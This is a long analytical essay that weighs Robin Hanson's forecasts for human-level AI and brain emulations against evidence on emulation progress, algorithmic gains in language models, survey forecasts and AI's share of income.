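Hanson backed his view with a bet against Joshua Fox. It will be settled when machines with at least human-level general intelligence first control more computing power than biological humans do, counting human brains as computers. If ems control more of the machines' share than other AI does, Fox pays Hanson the value at that time of $3,000 invested in S&P 500 index funds on the day of the bet. If other AI controls more, Hanson pays Fox the same amount. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense by then.

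The two men later added a clause for machines that only partly resemble a brain. They will judge whether the winning design is closer to a copy of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms in the AI journals of the day. An AI that borrowed a few principles from neuroscience would therefore probably count in Fox's favor.

Hanson made a similar bet with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. The bet is on whether ems will arrive before AGI built from scratch, and the winner depends on which of the two contributes more once few people still work. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected AI to push American growth above 5% a year by about 2035 to 2040. He posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. By the autumn of 2024, 71 forecasters had answered, and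 together they gave Hanson a 3% chance.

That is far from the even odds he had accepted from Fox. Anyone who expects human-level AI within a few decades has to bet against ems even if emulation is going well, so the difference doesn't mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic about brain research.

### How close emulation is now

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent account, and reviews progress on five animals, including humans. In the report, "emulation" means only a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. Hanson's economy needs only ems that behave like the original person, but they would have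 to do so in the new situations that workers constantly meet, where a model that has only learned to imitate past behaviour is likely to fail.

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
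| Adult fruit fly | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models that predict neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or roughly 1% | Detailed circuits from part of the cortex |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small samples in hospital patients | Human-scale runs with simplified neurons, as tests of hardware |

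The simulated worm can now wriggle, which it could not do convincingly when Alexander wrote. The largest success so far is the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

Computing is the closest of Hanson's three requirements to being met. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, which would fill four to seven of the leading AI chips of 2025. If the requirement scales with the number of neurons, a human brain would need roughly 4,000 to 9,000 chips. Computing clusters of that size exist, but Hanson's scenario requires ems to be cheap. At $2 an hour per chip, an em based on this simple model would cost at least $8,000 an hour, so prices would have to fall more than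 a hundredfold before it could compete with an engineer who earns $50 an hour. A more detailed model would cost more.

Scanning is quickly getting cheaper. Mapping the worm in the 1980s cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030 and uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as benchmarks. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so its budget works out to just over $1 per neuron. The cost may fall more slowly for mammals, because their neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a fish larva.

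Most of the expense of mapping a brain has been in checking the computer's tracing of the neurons. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Zanichelli and colleagues found that newer AI software has cut the main tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, so checking a cubic-millimetre sample now costs about as much as imaging it. Progress in ordinary AI thus helps emulation too, so Hanson can't treat the time until emulations and the time until human-level AI by ordinary methods as independent.

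Cell models are the furthest behind. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Scientists could fill in the missing values by recording the same brain's activity while it was alive, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult for whole mammal brains. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the size of brains researchers can map and the size of brains whose activity they can record.

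Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn the rules by which structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure both, and then apply them to larger brains. It isn't yet clear whether usable rules of this kind exist. No one knows, either, whether a faithful model can leave out hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or particular proteins, the question that divided Hanson and Rutt. The team estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

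The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* nevertheless describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away", well within Hanson's century. If that is right, he was too cautious about ems, but they could still arrive decades after ordinary AI.

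## Many small innovations or a few breakthroughs: what each implies for the date

Hanson expected ordinary AI to take two to four centuries and ems about one, but these are typical waits, and someone who accepts them could still worry that AI will arrive by surprise in 2040. Hanson answered that AI progress is not very *lumpy*, meaning that it comes mostly in small steps and only occasionally in a large jump. The same belief had made him doubt foom in 2008, and he applied it to the date in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts.

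### Why many steps make an early surprise unlikely

Suppose human-level AI takes N equal steps, one after another. Researchers have the same chance of finishing the current step in any year, and all N steps take 200 years on average. The standard deviation of the total time, which measures how widely outcomes spread around the average, is then 200/√N years.

| Steps (N) | Spread | Chance of finishing within 50 years | Chance of finishing within 100 years | Range holding 90% of outcomes |
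|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 22% | 39% | 10 to 599 years |
| 3 | 115 years | 4% | 19% | 55 to 420 years |
| 10 | 63 years | 0.03% | 3% | 109 to 314 years |
| 100 | 20 years | Negligible | Negligible | 168 to 234 years |

The top row is Hanson's example of a discovery with a 1-in-200 chance each year. Its date is very hard to predict, because researchers can't infer from a century of failure how near they are. With 100 steps, some take much longer than the average of two years and others much less, but the differences largely cancel. Three steps are enough to produce most of this effect, cutting the chance of AI within 50 years from 22% to 4%.

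Small steps also let researchers see how far they have come. Hanson told AI Impacts that a field that has taken many years to get halfway is very unlikely to cover the other half in the next five. In the ten-step version, with five steps done, the chance of finishing in five years is about 1 in 150,000, compared with 2.5% for a single breakthrough.

But if nine of the ten steps are done, the chance is 22%. The argument therefore works only if somebody knows roughly how many steps remain. Hanson conceded that a person with no idea how close the field is should treat the arrival date as more or less random. So his case against an early surprise depends on the judgement of the same veterans he surveyed.

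### What the number of steps cannot fix

The model's 200-year average is an assumption that could be wrong. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI takes 100 small steps, but gives an 80% chance that they take 200 years on average and a 20% chance that they take 40 years, about the figure implied by the larger 2016 survey of AI researchers. The chance of AI within 50 years is then about 20%, nearly as high as for a single breakthrough with a 200-year average. Almost all of that 20% comes from uncertainty about the average, which remains even if the forecaster is right that progress comes in small steps.

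Small steps also come faster when more money and computing power go into the work. If researchers now complete a step every two years and that rate grows by 5% a year, 100 steps take about 48 years, give or take two, instead of 200. The chance of finishing within 50 years rises from practically nothing to about 88%. A single breakthrough whose annual probability also grew by 5% a year would have only a 67% chance of arriving by then. Hanson was confident of a late date because he thought progress was not accelerating. Someone who also believes in small steps but thinks progress is accelerating should be confident of an early one.

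Real innovations also differ in size. Suppose one breakthrough accounts for half of the expected 200 years and 100 small steps account for the other half. The spread is back up to about 100 years, because nobody can say when the breakthrough will come. Yet AI within 50 years is still practically impossible, since the small steps alone take about a century. This example fits Hanson's remark that a big insight usually needs many smaller ones to make it work. But AI could arrive sooner if the breakthrough also sped up the small steps.

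### Evidence about the size of innovations

Hanson considered citation counts the most concrete measure of lumpiness. About a decade after his debate with Yudkowsky, in the Overcoming Bias post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he cited a paper in *Science* on how citations are spread among papers. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines fall on the same curve. Most papers get few citations, and by Hanson's account the most cited ones receive a fairly small share of the total. He proposed testing whether citations in machine learning were more unequal than those in other fields, as they should be if recent research there was unusually lumpy. He expected to find no such difference.

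The test is weaker than it looks because, according to the same *Science* paper, researchers are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations. That habit would produce a similar curve in every field, even if some fields made much bigger discoveries than others. Hanson recognized part of this problem, adding to the post that citations might reflect only an advance's rank within its field. In that case, the curves would match even if one field's best ideas were far bigger than another's. He thought this would be a surprising coincidence and suggested looking at the value of patents instead.

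Locomotives are better evidence, because engineers measured their performance directly. Hanson told AI Impacts that he remembered a series on the best locomotive at each date from about 1800, in which the biggest jumps in speed or energy efficiency made up a small part of the total improvement. But a locomotive does one job, so we can't infer from its history how many separate inventions a mind needs.

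Hanson thought human-level AI would take a great many small innovations rather than a few breakthroughs. In his view, a worker, company or country is capable mostly because of a large stock of specific knowledge, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He suspected that people who expect a few deep principles are thinking of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann and assuming that five things about him were better, rather than 100,000. Hanson compared the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code, 100 of which account for 90% of its running time. Someone who understood those 100 lines would know what the program was doing most of the time but still understand little of it. He pointed out that computers had long ago passed a cockroach's estimated processing power, yet no machine could do everything a cockroach does.

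AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. If the fastest trains had been gaining one mile an hour each year and a new engine added 20 at once, that would be a 20-year discontinuity. AI Impacts considered large discontinuities extremely rare across technologies and found no convincing argument that AI would have more of them, although it treated the matter as open.

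A reader of Hanson's post replied with the example of the first nuclear bomb. Physicists made many small improvements that each added nothing to the explosive yield, and then the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons. So results can jump without a large innovation. An observer could have seen the bomb getting closer by following the physicists' work, but not by looking only at yields.

In Hanson's account of human evolution, small improvements led to a large change. He told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have nearly the same architecture. Our ancestors became somewhat better at watching and copying others and at controlling their own hands and voices, until they passed a threshold beyond which culture could accumulate. If AI has a similar threshold, thousands of small innovations could still take people by surprise, unless they were measuring the abilities that mattered.

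In 2016 Open Philanthropy also funded Hanson to explore a future in which AI develops through small steps. The proposal, George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, budgeted $264,525 over three years. Hanson planned to collect models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, then describe AI systems near human level in the same terms, and finally forecast the social consequences. He expected this to be easier than forecasting the arrival of ems, because software is useful well before it reaches human level. Because the proposal assumes that AI will come from a steady accumulation of software tools, with no one in control of the process, the project could describe such a future but not show that it was likely.

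In the same years, Hanson studied ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of American jobs were. He reported in 2019 that the features that made jobs easy to automate were mundane and had hardly changed in twenty years. This fits steady progress, but as he said, most automation has nothing to do with AI research, so a jump in AI could easily be missing from the data.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

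Yudkowsky thought a large jump had already happened. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than the versions that had studied them. In remarks that Hanson quoted on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky stressed that the program had improved by discarding everything people knew about Go, and had done so very quickly. He took this as strong evidence against Hanson's view that AI would have to work slowly through what civilisation has learned. He wrote that it showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

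Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, and that one big advance in AI shouldn't change the estimate for AI. He added that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

The reply is fair, since any forecaster who expects occasional large advances will sometimes see one. But earthquakes are an awkward comparison for Hanson's larger argument. An earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy but is only about ten times rarer, so the few largest earthquakes account for most of the energy. If innovations were distributed like that, a handful of breakthroughs would largely determine when AI arrives. Hanson's argument requires the largest advances to make up a small part of the total, and the earthquake comparison gives no reason to expect that.

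Hanson made a better argument in 2019. He recalled a blog post showing that AlphaGo was ahead of the trend on a plot of Go ability against time, but on the trend when ability was plotted against the computing power devoted to the problem. This suggests that AlphaGo's success came mostly from using far more hardware than earlier teams, rather than from an extraordinary idea. That supports Hanson's view that innovations are mostly small, but it weakens his case on dates. A company that suddenly spends much more can bring a result forward by years, and a forecaster who extrapolates from past progress over time will predict it too late.

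Go is also a poor guide to AI in general. Unlike most work, it has exact rules and allows a program to play millions of games against itself and learn from every result.

### Where the gains in language models came from

Language models are a better test, because they do many kinds of work and researchers have tried to measure where their improvement came from. Researchers usually measure an innovation by how much computing it saves. A tenfold innovation lets developers train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing. Because these factors multiply, researchers calculate each innovation's share of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold innovation accounts for half of a hundredfold gain.

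The *transformer*, the 2017 design behind today's language models, is the obvious candidate for a breakthrough. It replaced older designs such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one piece at a time.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. The transformer reduced it by a factor of about 7, which was roughly 20% of the gains from algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of normal progress. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to more computing, through larger models and datasets, and only 5 to 40% to algorithms.

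Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. Their gains also overlapped, so a model with all of them gained a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with the amount of computing. The team estimated this advantage at a factor of about 77 for the amount of computing that notable models typically used in 2017, and 352 for the typical amount in 2023.

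Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data, multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by about 2.6. Together with the transformer, these make a total gain of about 3,360 times. The transformer accounts for 72% of that gain, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. They found that better data saved a factor of 12.0 and better models a factor of 3.7.

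| Study | Years | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Statistics on 231 published models | More computing did most; the transformer was about 20% of the algorithmic gains |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Small models, extrapolated to large ones | The transformer was 72% of the efficiency gains |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small models, scored on mostly multiple-choice tests | Better data saved about three times as much computing as better models |

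The results conflict less than they seem. Patel and Han's earliest model, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their experiment couldn't measure the switch to transformers. Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer reduces a model's errors by the same proportion at every size, so their analysis could capture little of any advantage that grows with scale. They noted that they might have understated the transformer's importance if it also made larger amounts of computing useful.

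All of these shares are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues tested models trained with about 1/100,000 of the computation used for the ones they drew conclusions about, so a small error in how fast the LSTM improves with scale would greatly change the factor of 352. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 3 to 46 for the transformer.

Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, reviews estimates of yearly software improvement in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The error bars on these estimates run from a factor of 1.1 to 300. Another review, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that three well-known estimates agree only by accident, because they measure different things.

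Progress since 2017 gives Hanson some support. Developers made many modest changes to the design and gained more from careful work on data, such as training a program to predict which texts will improve a model. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing, and considers better data the more likely explanation. But the best estimate is that one unusually valuable idea appeared around 2017, and its benefits kept growing as companies spent more. A breakthrough of this kind threatens Hanson's argument because it makes later steps come faster.

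How many years such a breakthrough saves depends on how fast computing grows. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the computing used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers who stayed with the LSTM could have made up a factor of 352 in about four years by spending more. If computing had only doubled every two years, as under Moore's law, they would have needed about 17 years. Growth in spending therefore made even this breakthrough matter less for the date. It also violated the assumption of a steady pace behind Hanson's forecast of centuries.

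### What Hanson said would change his mind

AI Impacts asked Hanson in 2019 what evidence would change his view. He said he would want to see actual innovations that had made a big difference to a system's performance, and suggested experiments that vary a system's architecture separately from the work that goes into it. He said that architecture hardly affects when AI arrives if it changes performance by 10%, but that if it changes performance by a factor of 10 or 100, a team with a better design could suddenly be far ahead of everyone else.

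Gundlach and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one he described, and their estimates for the transformer are well above 10 at 2017 scale and above 100 at 2023 scale. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is slightly below 10. The evidence he asked for has therefore probably appeared, as far as size is concerned.

The transformer did not give any company a sudden lead. Researchers at Google published it, and other companies soon built on it. Its advantage was also modest in small models, so nobody could have suddenly become 100 times better. Gundlach and colleagues point out that ideas like this are hard to recognise early, because their value may become clear only after somebody pays to train a very large model. Hanson hoped that experts could track progress and warn the world in time, but in 2017 they would have had trouble telling from small experiments how much the transformer would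 matter.

The best candidate for Hanson's second big lump is the *reasoning model*, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to these models.

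A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, suggests that the effect reached companies at different times, roughly doubling OpenAI's pace in mid-to-late 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If both changes had the same cause, it was a large idea that took only about a year to spread. The first reasoning models came seven years after the transformer, so whether the two count as consecutive lumps is a matter of judgment.

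A more recent jump may not have come from any large idea. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how badly 13 of its models predict a fixed body of the company's code, a measure called *loss*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Six months at the new rate puts OpenAI about three years ahead of its old trend.

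The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. At the old pace, two years of research would account for a little over half of the drop in those six months, and gw also points to computing power that OpenAI had not yet used. If gw is right, many small innovations produced a large jump because they reached the public together, and anyone who tracked only finished models would have underestimated how close the next advance was.

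### Which steps people have to take themselves

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disagrees with Hanson about what the steps are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. From afar, he says, modern AI may still look like older software, with a different technique for each ability.

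In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that machine learning gives people hope that they can find a general method and let it search for the right system. The question then, he said, is how simple that system is and how close current methods are to finding it. He doubted that any easy learning method would find the 100,000 small pieces that evolution had taken so long to assemble.

Hanson's post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, published on Overcoming Bias the same year, also separated the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks, the subject of a report by the researcher Eric Drexler. Progress could come in small steps and still produce systems that are lumpy in tasks, with each doing a great many jobs, as language models do.

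Hanson may therefore be right that a mind consists of a vast number of specific tools and still be wrong about the date. In the model of N steps, N is the number of tools that people have to discover one at a time. If a training run produces thousands of tools from data, they no longer count as separate steps, and the wait depends on the tools that training can't produce. Hanson's survey can't show how many of these remain, because most of his respondents were describing fields in which people still built the tools by hand.

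## The reply to language models and shorter forecasts, 2020 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2023, many forecasters moved their dates for human-level AI closer, some by more than a decade. Hanson still expected it to take more than a century. He regarded language models as the latest in a long series of impressive demonstrations, and thought the money people paid for AI's work was a better sign of how close human-level AI was. From 2023 he also argued that a falling population would almost stop innovation, perhaps before AI reached human level.

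### What moved other forecasters

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors fall at a predictable rate as its developers use more computing power, more data and a larger network. The company introduced GPT-3 the same year. It had trained the model only to predict text, but GPT-3 could also translate, answer questions and imitate many styles of writing. This suggested that more spending would produce systems that performed better and could do a wider range of tasks.

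Forecasters could then predict when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how much computing it needs and when somebody will be able to afford it. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra did this by comparing AI systems with the human brain. Her median for "transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms the economy, was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* lists two later models based on similar ideas. Davidson's model predicts full automation in 2040 on its best-guess settings, in 2027 on aggressive settings and never on conservative ones. Barnett's model extrapolates how well AI predicts its training data, and in early 2025 it gave a median of about 2033 for transformative AI.

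Such forecasts come out earlier than Hanson's because they extrapolate from the amount of computing used, which has grown very quickly, instead of from the passage of time. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times as much computing as developers now use to train a model. If the amount they use doubles every two years, they will reach that level in 40 years. If it grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models in the years before 2025, they will need only ten. The method's weakness is that nobody knows how much computing human-level AI needs, or whether more computing alone would produce it.

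OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the public began using language models in large numbers. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The respondents' combined forecast, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. The same method had given 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so 13 years of the 14-year shift came between the last two surveys.

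This change was too large to be a side effect of how the team ran the survey. The 2022 survey drew on two conferences and the 2023 survey on six venues, but the wider sample seemed to make little difference. The form of the question did matter. People who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for set years implied 34 years. Even that was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

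According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, forecasts that human-level AI would arrive soon became popular in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Scepticism followed later in 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

Forecasts still differ widely. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in 2026 the median forecast of LEAP, a forecasting panel, was 2050 for AGI if it arrives before 2100. The panel's definition requires an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. More than half of the panel must also agree that such an AI exists. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) quotes one of the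 earlier forecasts, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027.

| Forecaster | Made in | What has to happen | 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 |
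| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2116 |
| LEAP panel | 2026 | AI outperforms very good professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Hanson | About 2022 | A machine matches or exceeds most people in every intellectual domain | 2150 |

### Two questions, 69 years apart

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the dates for tasks and occupations in the table should be nearly the same. In the 2023 survey they were 69 years apart. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anybody would adopt it.

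Hanson had complained about the same mismatch in 2019, while discussing earlier surveys with AI Impacts. He said the two answers differed by about a factor of two and took this as a reason to trust neither. The mismatch has grown since then. Researchers expected a wait of 24 years from 2023 for tasks and 93 years for occupations, almost four times as long.

The gap between the two figures is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because no respondent answered both questions. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people about tasks and 774 others about occupations. But they assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and the gap still means that the wording greatly affected the answers.

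Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may have answered the question about occupations as if it concerned actual adoption, despite the instructions. In that case, 2116 is a forecast of when businesses, customers and governments will have changed, and machines could still be able to do everything by 2047.

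The question about all occupations also differed in what came before it. Respondents first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through particular cases may have made people expect a longer wait. This effect fits Hanson's own theory. He had predicted it, and he would say that the more concrete question produces the better answer.

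There is some evidence against that. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work as the last occupation that machines would take over. Less than three years later, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) quoted a description of programming as a profession in which programmers write less and less of the code. Programmers still have jobs, so the respondents could yet be right about the order. But thinking about a concrete case they knew well does not seem to have kept them from making a poor forecast.

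Unreliable answers can still be good evidence of change. Two thermometers that disagree by ten degrees are useless for finding the exact temperature, but if both rise by five degrees, the room has probably become warmer. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and their date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Hanson's objection applies to the dates but doesn't explain this shift. It doesn't support his own forecast either, since even the later date is 34 years before 2150.

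### A median of 2150

Hanson gave that figure, a median of roughly 2150, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* The technology publication Return had asked six people when a machine would match or exceed most humans in "every learning, reasoning, or intellectual domain". The essay is undated, but Hanson probably wrote it in 2021 or 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The demonstrations he described as making the news were GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, and he did not mention ChatGPT.

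Hanson said that his uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and he offered to bet on it. The two statements are consistent. If AI had the same chance of arriving each year and a median arrival time of 128 years, the chance of it arriving within thirty years would be about 15%. Hanson expected many small steps, so his own figure was presumably lower.

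In *The Age of Em*, he had estimated that ordinary AI would take two to four centuries. The new date is earlier, partly because it also covers ems. He guessed that ems were "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. He still expected the economy to double every few months or faster after that.

### Seventy years of demonstrations

In the Return essay, Hanson explained his caution with a story about himself. In 1983, as a 25-year-old graduate student in physics, he read about dramatic new demonstrations of AI and concluded that machines must be close to outthinking people. He left his studies and moved to Silicon Valley to work on AI. He later realised that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He argued that people are bad at judging how close machines are to human-level ability because their own minds feel simple and they can't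 see most of the complexity in them.

This is a good reply to anyone whose main evidence is an astonishing demonstration. In 2019 he had asked people who expected AI soon to set aside what they knew about the technology and consider only how the situation looked from outside. He wanted evidence that things had already changed, and he would not accept a prediction that they soon would.

But the record alone does not justify much confidence that human-level AI is decades away. When nothing is known in advance about the rate of success, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next attempt a chance of 1 in n + 2 after n failures in a row. Hanson counted three earlier booms when he spoke to AI Impacts, so the current one would have a chance of 1 in 5. If each of the seven decades of demonstrations is counted as a failure instead, the next decade would have a chance of 1 in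 9. The chance of success in at least one of the next three decades would be 27%, which is high for someone who is pretty sure it will not happen in thirty years.

The rule is also too simple because it treats every boom as an identical attempt. If AI improves from one boom to the next, later booms start closer to the goal. Even the final boom will follow a long list of false alarms, so a forecaster can't identify it from that list and has to compare the booms themselves.

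Language models can do a wider range of tasks than most earlier AI demonstrations, and Hanson had considered such breadth important. He therefore had one less reason to discount them, although a system can do many tasks without doing them well enough to replace a worker.

Recent forecasts provide another outside view, which suggests that people expect too little progress rather than too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. Eighteen months is a short period compared with Hanson's seventy years, and progress on tests need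 not lead to human-level AI. Still, someone who wants to learn from past errors has to decide whether today's forecasts are more likely to repeat the excessive optimism of 1983 or the excessive caution of 2025.

80,000 Hours asked whether 2026 was just another cycle of hype. It had earlier suggested that, behind the swings in opinion, AI had "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month" for years. That is close to Hanson's general picture of steady small gains, but it does not fit his expectation that this boom will fade like the others, which requires the gains to slow or to stop short of what investors have paid for.

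### The AI income share

Hanson preferred to gauge AI by the *AI income share*, the part of all income that people pay for the work of AI systems, rather than by demonstrations. In the Return essay he wrote that human workers earn far more in the world economy than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. Once it was high, he wrote, it would be time to worry about AI displacing people.

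The gauge has several advantages. Customers don't keep paying for a system that works only in demonstrations, and total income covers every kind of work, so one spectacular success in a game barely changes it. It also doesn't require researchers to judge the distance to human-level AI, which nobody can measure.

The trouble is that income depends on price as well as on the amount of work done:

AI income share = (price of AI work × amount of AI work) / total income

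AI's share of income will understate how much work it does if its prices are low. Suppose people earn 10% of all income from some kind of work, and AI then takes over all of it at a hundredth of the price. AI's share is only about 0.1%, although it has displaced a tenth of the workforce as measured by pay. Customers would have to buy a hundred times as much of the work for AI to earn what the people did. In *Robin Hanson: AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, a 2026 interview with Geoff Nielsen of the research firm Info-Tech, Hanson himself predicted that competition would push AI prices down to the cost of supplying the service and that investors in the leading companies would lose their money.

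A low share can also be misleading if it is growing fast. A share of 0.01% reaches 10% in ten years if it doubles every year, but takes almost a thousand years if it grows by 0.01 percentage points a year. Hanson thought steady growth was closer to the truth. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution lists the contrast between exponential growth in computing power and steady growth in automation as a topic of its interview with him. His study of American jobs supports this view, but it mostly covered automation without AI, so it is weak evidence about how quickly AI's income will grow.

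Hanson's 1998 model suggests that AI's share of income would give little warning. In that kind of model, the exponent on an input equals its share of income when markets are competitive, so computers earn 2% of income while they only assist workers and 27% once machines can replace workers. Even in the version where machines take over one type of job at a time, most of the change could happen within four years. A government that waited for a high AI share before preparing would have very little time.

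AI's share of income could rise before or after AI reaches human level, depending on how quickly AI improves and how quickly people adopt it. AI can earn money by doing parts of jobs long before it can do whole ones, so if it improves slowly, its income will rise well before it reaches human level. If it improves faster than businesses can reorganise, its income will lag. Scott Alexander expects a lag. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he gives a median estimate of about four years between AI that could handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outclasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He thinks that spreading the first kind of AI through the economy will probably take longer than that. In that case, AI could surpass the best human experts while people still earned most of the income from work that it could already do.

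Evidence on the speed of improvement is mixed. MIT FutureTech notes that AI was still failing more than 95% of remote freelance projects in tests, which helps explain why it might earn little from such work. It also cites findings by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech says its own research overturns an earlier view of how AI could overtake workers. If abilities arrive in surges, a low income share today is a poor guide to the share five years from now. The gauge works best if progress is gradual and adoption is quick. But gradual progress is part of what Hanson set out to show, so the gauge can't provide independent evidence for it.

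### Insurance that does not need a date

In 2023 Hanson repeated his doubts about foom and estimated from past economic transitions that the next one would take roughly a decade. He thought this was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with AI systems. But a decade is not long for people who own little besides their ability to work. On Overcoming Bias he proposed that they insure themselves against losing their jobs to machines, with a policy designed so that nobody would need to know when that might happen.

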